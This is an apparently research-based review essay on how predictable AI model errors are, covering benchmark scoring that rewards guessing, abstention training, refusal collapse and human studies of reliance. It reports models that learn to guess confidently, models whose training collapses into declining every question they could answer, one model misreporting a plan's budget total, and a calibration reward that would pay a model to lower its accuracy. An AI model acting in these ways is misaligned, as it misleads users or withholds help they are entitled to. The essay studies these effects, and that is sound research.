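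The random share of a model's error can rise even as its random error falls. Suppose that on every question a model gives one particular wrong answer in 40% of its runs and the right answer in the rest. Measured by squared error, its bias² is 0.32 and its variance 0.48, so 60% of the error is random. If an upgrade reduces wrong answers to 10% of runs, bias² falls to 0.02 and variance to 0.18. Random error has fallen by more than half, but its share has risen to 90%. Users are better off with the new model, even though *The Hot Mess of AI* would class it as more incoherent.

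People can learn to predict systematic errors but not random ones, though they can make random errors rarer. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error that was random for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that has already sent a refund can't go back and redo it, so averaging is of little use there.

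Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because most of their tasks had clear right answers, and they saw no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They accept that where such a mismatch exists, systematic error could dominate as models improve.

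### The same mistake ten times

Repeating a question can't expose a systematic error, because the model gives the same wrong answer again. Wu and Xiao (2026) produced such errors in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* by asking questions about documents that give familiar words a special meaning. One contract used "Trademarks" to mean only the names on an attached list, and another clause required a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only the reporting clause wrongly answered that the distributor also had to report a similar name that was not on the list. It answered correctly once it was given the definition.

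Most of the repeated tests used DeepSeek V4 Flash and 761 multiple-choice questions about invented businesses. The model got 229 wrong on its first attempt. The researchers then drew ten more answers to each question, and the model repeated the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of those 229. Taking the majority answer corrected only 38% of the original errors, and 35% of those on questions about familiar words with a new meaning.

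Confidence was also a poor indicator of errors on these redefined words. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the ten samples disagreed more on the wrong one only about 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Stated confidence was lower for the wrong answer 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Asking a stronger model reduced the errors but left many. GPT-6 Astra got 18% of a matched set of questions wrong, compared with 28.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Astra's error rate was 36.5% on the questions about redefined words. A second opinion from DeepSeek would often have been wrong too, since it missed 78% of the shared questions that Astra missed, compared with an expected 29% if the two models' errors were unrelated.

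Anyone who knew what the model hadn't seen could still have predicted these errors. Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%. A company whose software shows a model only extracts from its contracts can foresee the problem and include the definitions. Wu and Xiao also found that a much smaller model could identify the difficult questions. Given a question that DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong and one that it got right, a score from the small model ranked the missed question as riskier about 85% of the time. But calculating that score requires the answer key, so researchers can use it to choose test questions, not to screen users' requests.

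The error rates themselves are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and Xiao wrote questions that depend on missing information. Models also drafted the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 of the invented-business questions, both agreed with the key on 18.

### Easy and hard planning problems

The models in the 2024 study had no range of easy tasks where users could rely on them, but some newer models come much closer to having one. In *BANGLAPLAN*, Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) tested models on 1,000 planning problems in Bangla, such as arranging clinic appointments or sharing out relief rice. About a quarter of the problems have no solution, and the model has to recognise this. The researchers classed a problem as easy if solving it required up to 10 constraints and facts, and as hard if it required more than 20.

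On problems that had a solution, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna found the correct plan for 96% of the easy ones and 69% of the hard ones. Given equal numbers of each, someone who delegated only the easy problems to Luna would avoid most of its errors, though a 4% error rate may still be too high for some jobs. Masud and colleagues did not check their difficulty labels against how hard people find the problems, so someone who judged difficulty by instinct might do worse than someone who counted the constraints. They also ran Luna at a low reasoning effort setting, and a higher one might have changed the results.

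Reasoning before answering brought a particularly large gain. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B solved 19.5% of the solvable problems, gave wrong plans for 39.5% and classified 41% as impossible. With reasoning, it solved 76.9%, gave wrong plans for 14.5% and classified 2% as impossible. In the 2024 study, wrong answers had replaced many of the non-answers. Here, wrong plans and mistaken claims of impossibility both fell, although classifying a problem as impossible is a claim rather than an admission of uncertainty.

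The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 98.7% of all the problems, which supports the view that capable models will become reliable. Rabanser and colleagues consider that argument practically irrelevant, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. But Sol is already close to perfect, at least on these planning problems. Three of its 13 errors were plans that met every constraint and the main objective but broke a rule for choosing between equally good options.

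Another of Sol's errors would have been easy to miss. Given a problem with no solution, it proposed a plan that went one taka over the budget of 61,799 taka, but it reported the total as 60,300. A user who trusted that total would have thought the plan was comfortably within budget.

### Words and exam problems that models misjudge

Other tests show that a task can be easy for people and hard for models. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared models' answers to 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles with results from 10,000 human players per puzzle. Players form words from seven letters, one of which is required in every word. On average, 91% of players found "data" when it was a valid answer, but the models missed it 94% of the time. The models also usually missed "papa" and "illicit", which more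 than 80% of players found.

Weaker models contributed heavily to these figures, because 30 of the 39 configurations used versions of Qwen3 and only nine used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5-mini. The word "data" appeared in five puzzles, which gave the configurations 195 chances to find it, but they found it only about 12 times. Even if the nine stronger configurations had accounted for every success, they would still have missed the word almost three-quarters of the time.

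The words the stronger models missed matched the words people missed somewhat more closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, most Qwen3 models scored about 0.3, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini scored just over 0.4. The comparison slightly favours people because the game offers them optional hints. A missed word is also a milder failure than a false statement. GPT-5-mini at its highest setting found 68% of the accepted words, and 89% of the words it listed were correct.

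Akimitsu (2026) found in *Wrong and More Confident* that a model's rating of a problem's difficulty can mislead people who use it to decide whether to trust the answer. He gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. But on average, the models rated the problems as easier when the passage was present. Accuracy fell most on problems that the models rated as easy.

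The answers showed few other signs of trouble. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in about 85% of responses, with or without the passage. Across five attempts at the same problem, answers were on average almost as stable with the passage as without it, but models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models switched between answers. Users who run a problem several times are therefore more likely to notice an error with a reasoning model, although Akimitsu found no evidence that reasoning made models less vulnerable to the irrelevant passage.

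## Whether the trade-off is built in or comes from training incentives

Even the newest models give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Developers can change this if it comes from what they reward, but if it is an unavoidable result of capability, users can only work around it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that much of it comes from rewards, because nearly all language model tests favour guessing. Training experiments since then suggest that developers can remove many errors while losing few correct answers, but that the losses rise steeply as they try to remove the rest.

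### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above 0. This is true even of guessing someone's birthday at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If two models know the same facts and only one admits when it doesn't know, the one that always guesses will rank higher.

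Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

The same incentive can arise during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a common version that compares several responses to the same question. Suppose one response is "I don't know" and another is an invented answer. If both score −1, training favours neither, but if "I don't know" scores 0 instead, training favours it.

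### A penalty for wrong answers

To remove the incentive to guess, a test can deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose its designers want a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right then gains by answering if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

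At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% confident expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% confidence it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions. A single model could then do best at every threshold by answering more readily when the penalty is low. They accept that an inherent trade-off exists when the threshold is unstated, because a cautious model will do better under a high penalty and a bolder one under a low penalty.

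Stating the penalty for wrong answers does little for models that developers have already trained to answer everything. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score higher by never answering. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, and newer ones may respond better. The result suggests benchmarks with stated penalties will help mainly by changing what developers train for.

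### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives two more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones. It ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. A small change in scoring could therefore alter which model a developer prefers.

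The comparison shows that two models can have nearly the same accuracy and very different error rates. It doesn't show that a change in incentives caused the difference, because OpenAI trained the models differently and they may have learned different facts. The more cautious model also isn't good at identifying which questions it can answer correctly. For every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 26 of those wrong, so if each wrong answer lost one point, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

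gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers are also harder to forecast in one respect. Someone who assumes that every o4-mini answer to such questions is wrong will be correct about 76% of the time, but the same assumption about gpt-5-thinking-mini is correct only 54% of the time. Abstention has removed many errors, but the remaining answers are still untrustworthy.

Reasoning before answering is not enough on its own to make a model decline questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason first, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But o4-mini also reasons first, and it declined only 1% of the questions.

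### Training on what people find hard

In their 2024 *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues propose training models on how difficult people expect tasks to be and the mistakes people make when checking answers, a broader approach than penalising wrong answers. They say this would require much larger collections of people's judgements, which developers could also use to train other AI systems to supervise the training. The aim would be "the right level of avoidance". For medicine and other critical uses, they suggest models with a built-in option to decline, or separate AI supervisors.

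Some of the same researchers had earlier suggested penalising errors on easy tasks more heavily. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points on a task nearly everyone can do and 1 point on a very hard one. By the formula above, the model should attempt the easy task only if it is at least 90% confident, but the hard one if it is at least 50% confident. Some wrong answers to simple sums would then be replaced by refusals, which would puzzle users but be easy to notice.

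Rewarding concordance alone would be risky because a model can raise its score by failing more of the hard tasks, which ties its success more closely to difficulty. Developers would have to reward correct answers as well. The proposal is also less tested than penalties for errors, because the training experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues used the same penalty for errors on easy and hard questions.

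### What abstention training costs

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. They trained separate copies from the same starting point with different penalties for errors, so this is a much better controlled comparison than OpenAI's. The results come from 2,538 problems, each of which the models attempted 16 times:

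| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave about one fewer right answer and five fewer wrong answers per 100 problems, a trade most users would accept. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 eliminated another 25 right answers but only 3.5 more wrong ones, so the model lost about seven right answers for each error it avoided. That can still be worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but it is a poor trade for someone who wants help with homework.

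A developer can recover some of the lost answers by combining the models. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a bolder one whenever the answer was "I don't know". When the sequence ended with the model trained at a penalty of 1, it got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong. Adding the model trained without a penalty raised right answers to 90% and errors to 10%. The sequence needs little compute, averaging fewer than 1.6 model calls per problem, but it still replaces some abstentions with errors.

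Other experiments also found that moderate incentives work better than strong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for answering "I don't know" and found that moderate rewards could cut errors significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could earn full marks by never answering, so the researchers added a KL penalty, which penalises moving too far from the original model's behaviour. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a moderate KL penalty, it kept the original model's accuracy on short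 questions when it was required to answer. The training therefore seems to have preserved what the model knew, but users who let it decline would still miss some right answers.

### When a penalty silences the model

Penalties can also lead a model to stop answering. *KARL* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. When only right answers earned a reward, abstention quickly fell to zero while accuracy rose. When abstaining also earned a fixed reward, abstention rose rapidly, accuracy fell, and the models often ended up declining every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions earned the highest reward in those groups, so the model learned to abstain before it could learn to answer.

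Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may then stay silent. Let *a* be the model's probability of answering and *m* the average score it would get by answering. With a penalty of 3, *m* is 4*q* − 3, where *q* is the probability that the answer is right. In a simplified model, training changes the tendency to answer, *v*, in proportion to

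*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

Here *v*₀ is the original model's tendency to answer, and *β* is the strength of the KL penalty that pulls the model back towards the original. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one question in 1,000. The effects of the reward for good answers and of the KL penalty are then both about 250 times weaker, so neither does much to make the model answer again.

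This mechanism operates only if answering every question loses points on average and the model's tendency to answer is linked across questions, so that losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that a model able to adjust to each question separately would not collapse in this way. They also warn that a collapse can look like progress, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering.

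They then produced the collapse in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of questions chosen to meet the first condition. On 500 questions the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering. All three repetitions gave the same result. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering, but started again after more than 6,000 steps.

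Some of the results in *Honesty over Accuracy* fit this account. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined everything. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but later declined only about 10%. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided runaway refusal because it used a penalty of only 1, and perhaps because its training questions made answering worthwhile on average.

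Training may also apply a different penalty for wrong answers from the one the developer intended. A common method divides each score by the spread of scores among the sampled responses. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are "I don't know" and one is an answer. After the division, that answer has the same weight whether it earned 1 point or lost 9, because a larger loss also increases the spread. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the confidence threshold becomes 50% whatever penalty the developer chose. A model meant to answer only at 90% confidence would then learn to answer at 60% too.

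### Training confidence instead of refusal

Che and colleagues' solution is to have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The training score combines a reward for right answers with the Brier score for the reported confidence. Because the model always answers, it keeps getting feedback on which answers are right. The developer sets a confidence threshold when deploying the model and can change it without retraining.

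In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to around 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy ended at 94% and the Brier score at 0.05. Accuracy and calibration can therefore improve together. But the reward for right answers alone could have raised accuracy, so these figures don't show whether accuracy would have risen more without training for calibration.

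The evidence conflicts on whether confidence training is better than a direct penalty. Whenever errors carried a penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues' method scored higher on MATH than a model trained to state its confidence in words. Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's internal state and did not test confidence expressed in words. They also chose questions to make answering everything a losing strategy. A developer who expects most answers to be right may have less reason to avoid a direct penalty.

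### The trade-off that remains

Like screening, abstention loses some right answers unless the model can perfectly separate them from its wrong ones. The MATH experiment is direct evidence of this loss. Better incentives can lead a model to use the information it has about its own reliability, but the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks had little such information.

Some errors also arise before training rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to imitate text will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but it can't supply the missing birthdays unless it adds information.

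Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are not inevitable, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could decline every question it can't answer with them. Such a program would be useless for most requests. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The proof applies to idealised models and doesn't establish how much range a practical system has to give up.

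A weaker argument is that a model with limited capacity can't fully serve two objectives. OpenAI replies that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The company also says that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

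The available experiments give only indirect evidence about capacity. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to whichever penalty the prompt stated. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. This is evidence against one model being best at every threshold. But the researchers suspect that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. If so, the problem lies in the training method, and more capacity might not solve it.

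Finally, a model trained to predict its own success may learn to make that success easier to predict. Che and colleagues prove that a reward for calibration alone creates this incentive on hard questions. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and reports this honestly. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it were right only 10% of the time and reported that honestly, its score would improve to 0.09. The unpredictability measure *Q* has the same weakness, since it is zero for a system that always fails.

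The remedy is to reward correctness more than calibration. If a right answer earns 2 extra points and the calibration part of the score is 1 minus the Brier score, the example model's expected score is 1.56 at 40% accuracy and 1.11 at 10%, so lowering its accuracy no longer raises its score. Che and colleagues used this weighting in their training, and accuracy rose. They proved that a pure calibration reward creates the harmful incentive, but they have not observed a model acting on it.

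## Whether people can foresee a system's errors

Even if training gives a system's errors a clear pattern, users benefit only if they learn that pattern. In experiments, people can learn a simple pattern when they find out straight away whether each answer was right. They do worse with language models, partly because a model's success on one question is a weak guide to its success on another. People also tend to overestimate how well they can predict a system.

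### What people infer from a few answers

Nobody can try a language model on every question before relying on it, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan show in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) how this can make a stronger model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics will give it single-variable problems too. She will get a higher share of wrong answers from it than from the arithmetic model, even though the second model does at least as well on every question.

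To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks on subjects including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. With most random pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead people to revise it. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

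People revised their estimates of a model's ability in fairly predictable ways. Given a pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and a pair that had not, BERT rated the first pair as more likely to change them about 81% of the time. But people's inferences were sometimes wrong. Participants who saw a model work out where a football player ended up after several swaps became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle. Llama-2 70B solved the first puzzle but failed the second.

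Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their results. The score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is a person's estimate of the chance that it is right, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A higher *α* represents a more cautious user, who gives the model a question only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so the final scores run from 0 to 1.

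GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because a few good answers make people overconfident.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, a model's score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions it gets wrong. So people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a slightly over 60% chance of being right on the questions they failed, differing by only one or two percentage points. The score also barely reflects how much less often GPT-4 fails. Suppose a strong model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and a weak one gets 60 wrong. If users accept 62% of the strong model's errors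 and 61% of the weak one's, they will accept about 12 wrong answers from the strong model and 37 from the weak one.

The estimates in this comparison also came from BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. Nobody in the study decided whether to use GPT-4 for a real task, and regular users see many answers. The calculus example still shows that a better model can serve people worse, but how often this happens is unknown. The clearer result is that all eight models scored below 0.4 at the highest threshold, so people would have been overconfident in the weak models' wrong answers too.

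### Judging an answer after seeing it

Users who fail to foresee an error may still catch it when they read the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this in the second survey of their *Nature* study, in which participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The researchers were looking for a range of easy questions on which models made few errors and people noticed those errors.

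They found such a range only for easy additions and, more broadly, for anagrams. People can usually check the answer to an anagram without already knowing it. For example, anyone can see whether "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq", but most people would need a map to check which city is the largest within 39 km of Akil.

Participants could recognise hard questions, and the models made more errors on them. Yet participants were no more likely to reject answers to these questions, and they often marked wrong ones as correct. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. But lack of knowledge doesn't fully excuse the mistakes, because participants could have answered "unsure".

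### Learning a simple pattern of errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave people a better chance to learn. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin classified objects on an assembly line as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

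If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts every verdict earns nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A worker who knows which objects Marvin gets wrong can earn $3.20 per 100 objects. If Marvin's errors were random, practice would not raise a worker's expected earnings above zero.

The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so the only thing workers could learn was where Marvin failed. In one version it failed on all small circles. One worker accepted Marvin's verdict on a small red circle, lost money, and began to override it on those. She then lost money on small blue circles and had to learn about them separately. It took her about 45 objects to work out that colour didn't matter.

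Workers generally improved with practice. They scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when there were two such combinations. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased. Bansal and colleagues also report that workers learned a pattern better if it had no random exceptions.

Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried but couldn't find the pattern. The game was also easier than most real work because workers learned immediately whether each verdict was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about history may never find out that the answer was wrong.

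People who know what triggers a system's failures can sometimes prevent them, as well as avoid using the system when it would fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a simulated battle in which researchers gave the AI deliberate flaws. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A participant who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner with their own units, so that the AI kept fighting. Participants who understood the AI better also made better decisions about when to use it.

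### Patterns that look strange to people

A pattern of errors can be easy to learn even if it doesn't match what people find difficult. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Some people saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with 50 cents paid for each success.

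The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex diagrams, by making the tool seem less predictable. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple ones and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier studies cited by Anthis and colleagues had found that people rate a model as less accurate when it fails on tasks labelled easy.

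Anthis and colleagues suggest that how clearly users can see a pattern in a system's errors matters separately from whether they expected that pattern. People rely on calculators without hesitation, even though no person combines excellent arithmetic with an inability to converse. If this is right, developers could make a system easier to rely on without raising its difficulty concordance, as long as users can learn where it fails.

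The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it made the pattern unusually easy to see. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, so the failures were clustered at one end of the sequence. An average bid also doesn't show whether people bid less on the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, as they would if they were using the pattern.

Bids also changed little with the number of errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rates participants had seen, the chance to use the tool was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so they undervalued the most accurate version the most. They may have bid too low partly because they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their own skill.

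### Updates that break what users have learned

Users' knowledge of a system's errors is useful only until those errors change. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes another study using the Marvin game, in which workers judged 150 objects. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For other workers, Marvin began to fail on objects it had judged correctly before the update.

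Workers did better with an update that introduced no new errors than they would have without one, but those who faced new errors did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their performance later stabilised, so at least part of the loss may have been temporary. A doctor who uses the same system for years could make up for a few bad weeks if the next update doesn't come first, but those weeks can matter a great deal if the new errors harm patients.

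Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version was right on 80 cases and the new one is right on 76 of those, the score is 95%. Cases the old version got wrong don't count, so correcting them doesn't change the score.

The researchers tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates by training programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. They trained each program on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. The successors were all better at ranking high-risk cases above low-risk ones, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%.

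The lowest score, for a program predicting hospital deaths, calls for some caution. Suppose the old program was right on 70 of 100 cases. A successor with a score of 40% would be right on 28 of those and at most the other 30, for a total of no more than 58. It would be less accurate than the old program, however well it ranked patients by risk. The other scores are easier to reconcile with an improvement in accuracy.

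Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they penalise in training. Bansal and colleagues minimise *L* + *λD*, where *L* is the usual penalty for errors and *D* is an extra penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right. A higher *λ* puts more weight on avoiding new errors. Developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains required larger losses. The method compares the new version with the old one, so developers don't need to know what each user has learned.

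### Feeling able to predict

People may not notice that they are bad at predicting a system. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), participants guessed whether people and an AI would succeed at landing a spaceship in a computer game. They predicted the AI's landings less accurately than the people's, and they underestimated this difference. According to the preprint, they also overestimated their own skill at predicting. A supervisor who made the same mistakes might watch an AI no more closely than a human colleague. The study used one game with one kind of task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

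*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system feels to people. They rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", on a scale from 1 to 7. In one study, 200 people saw 20 examples of how a simple program classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They then predicted how it would classify new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

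The program added up a score for each word and handled negation badly, so it classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants who could tell a good review from a bad one could predict the program's errors by predicting its output. They felt fairly confident that they could predict the program, with an average rating of 5.4, but their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.05).

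Participants who used versions of the program with random noise in the word scores predicted its output less accurately but felt just as able to predict it. People felt more able to predict the output when the program explained its decisions with a heatmap highlighting the important words than when a bar chart showed the same information, but their predictions were no better.

People's feeling that they can predict a program may still say something about how well they can. When Schuff and colleagues controlled for trust and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program predicted it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. The two feelings tended to occur together, so their opposite relationships with accuracy may have hidden each other in the simple correlation.

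Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the restaurant reviews and mistook it for knowledge of the program. An earlier study in the same paper fits this explanation. In it, 200 people rated an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, a task on which they had no prior opinions. Their ratings did vary with how predictable the researchers had made the program. People often ask chatbots about familiar subjects, and could likewise mistake their own knowledge of the subject for knowledge of the chatbot. A company that wants to know whether users can foresee its system's errors should therefore test their predictions as well as ask how predictable the system feels.

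### When people stop checking

People can also miss errors because they have stopped looking for them. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Some recruiters used a good AI, some used a worse one and some had no AI. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse decisions than those with the worse AI.

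This is a problem for anyone who expects that combining a more capable system with a human checker will give a safer result. It is less clearly a problem for predictable systems, because the recruiters' AIs differed in quality rather than in how regular their errors were. A recruiter who knew which applications the AI misjudged could concentrate on those and safely spend little time on the rest.

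That division of work becomes risky if an update moves the errors into the part nobody checks. Workers in the Marvin game could discover such a change quickly, because each wrong verdict they accepted cost them 16 cents. A recruiter who rejects a strong applicant on bad advice may never learn that the advice was wrong.

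## When a weaker but more foreseeable system is worth more

Knowing where a system will fail is useful only if somebody can do better on those cases at a reasonable cost. Whether a weaker system is then the better choice depends on the harm an error does, the cost of human work and the skill of the person doing it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put these factors into a simple model and argue that it can be worth giving up a little accuracy for more predictable performance.

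### Accepting an answer or solving the case

In the model, a person sees the system's answer and its stated confidence. She then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case herself. A correct final decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *β* points, whoever made it. Solving the case costs her another *λ* points in time and effort. If she gets a share *a* of cases right, solving one is worth on average

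*a* − (1 − *a*)*β* − *λ*.

Accepting an answer with a probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*β*. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

*p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

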